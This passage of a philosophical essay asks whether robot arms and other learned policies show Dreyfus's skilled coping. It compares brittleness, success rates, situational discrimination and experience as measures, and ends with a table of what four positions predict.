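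But brittleness is a poor measure by itself, because an arm can do badly without being brittle. We also have to consider how often the arm succeeds, which again requires choosing how to weight the changes. Suppose a second arm succeeds in 12 of 20 trials under each of the six changes in the table. It does better than the first arm if we weight all six changes equally (60% to 55%), but worse if we count only the first three (60% to 90%).

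Kikkert describes two surgeons who are hard to rank. One succeeds more often across all patients, and the other succeeds more often with patients of a particular type. We can compare them on either measure, but there may be no further fact about which surgeon is more able. Similarly, a robot might have good control over a few situations or weak control over many.

Dreyfus's account suggests a different measure, the number of situations an agent can tell apart and respond to differently. His 2002 paper cites an estimate that a chess master can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position, and suggests that a driver may distinguish about as many situations on the road. An arm that makes the same movement whether the instruction mentions soup or sauce treats two situations as one. This measure comes closer to capturing coping than a success rate does, but the distinctions have to be useful.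 A policy that responds differently when there is a patterned mat under a bowl would do better to ignore the mat.

Dreyfus would also doubt that more success always means more coping. General-purpose AI models can be more robust than fast learned policies while being less like his expert, because they stop to reason between movements. So even if coping has degrees, robustness may not measure them.

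### Experience and concern

The remaining position is that brittleness is irrelevant because coping depends on experiencing a situation or caring about it. Some of Dreyfus's writing supports this. Gehrman and Schwenkler suggest that he would distinguish an absorbed expert from someone on autopilot by what the activity is like for the person doing it and for an observer, who might notice a relaxed posture or the grinding of gears. But Dreyfus also accepted that skilled people often feel no tension. He compared their sensitivity to deviations to a radio beacon that guides a plane by signaling only when it strays off course. As with Shakeri's argument about Care, a robot's performance can't show whether it has experience or concern, so anyone who takes this position has to give up brittleness as an argument.

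### What if robots keep getting more robust?

The four positions lead to different expectations about future robots.

| Position | What we should expect if it is right | Could its holders accept that robots cope? |
|---|---|---|
| Brittleness refutes coping | Unfamiliar kinds of change keep defeating robots, whatever engineers add to the training | Yes, if robots can handle changes that nobody prepared them for |
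| The skill is real but narrow | The range widens as practice becomes more varied, perhaps unevenly | They already accept it for some robots |
| Coping comes in degrees, and brittleness measures them | Robots get better at adjusting and recovering as they become less brittle | Yes, to a growing extent |
| Coping depends on experience or concern | Nothing in particular | Only with evidence that the robot has experiences or that something matters to it |

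People who think brittleness refutes coping can point to the Go programs that learned to resist one trick and then lost to new ones. But they also have to explain LocoFormer, which learned within seconds to walk with a locked knee, a kind of damage its training had not included. If such cases became common in robots that handle objects, it would be hard to argue that engineers had only trained the robots for more conditions.

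The uneven progress so far fits the view that the skill is narrow. Varied demonstrations made one policy much better at handling new camera positions but barely helped when the arm started from a different pose. General-purpose models adapt well to new layouts but are slow and handle contact poorly. Both cases make it hard to use brittleness as a single measure of coping.

In 2007, Dreyfus thought that a machine without a body and needs like ours could not learn to act intelligently in our world, and that detailed models of human bodies and brains had no chance of being built in practice. If robots without any such model became as dependable in strangers' kitchens as people are, that would count heavily against him. He could reply that the robots had borrowed their sense of what matters from human demonstrations. That might well be true, but a child also learns much of what matters in a kitchen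 from other people.

A critic could respond to each improvement by demanding that the robot handle a wider range of conditions, or by saying that it still doesn't care about the cups. Demanding a wider range is fair if people can handle the new conditions with the same equipment and the critic names those conditions before the test. The objection about caring may be fair too, but it is a different argument, and the robot's earlier failures don't support it.
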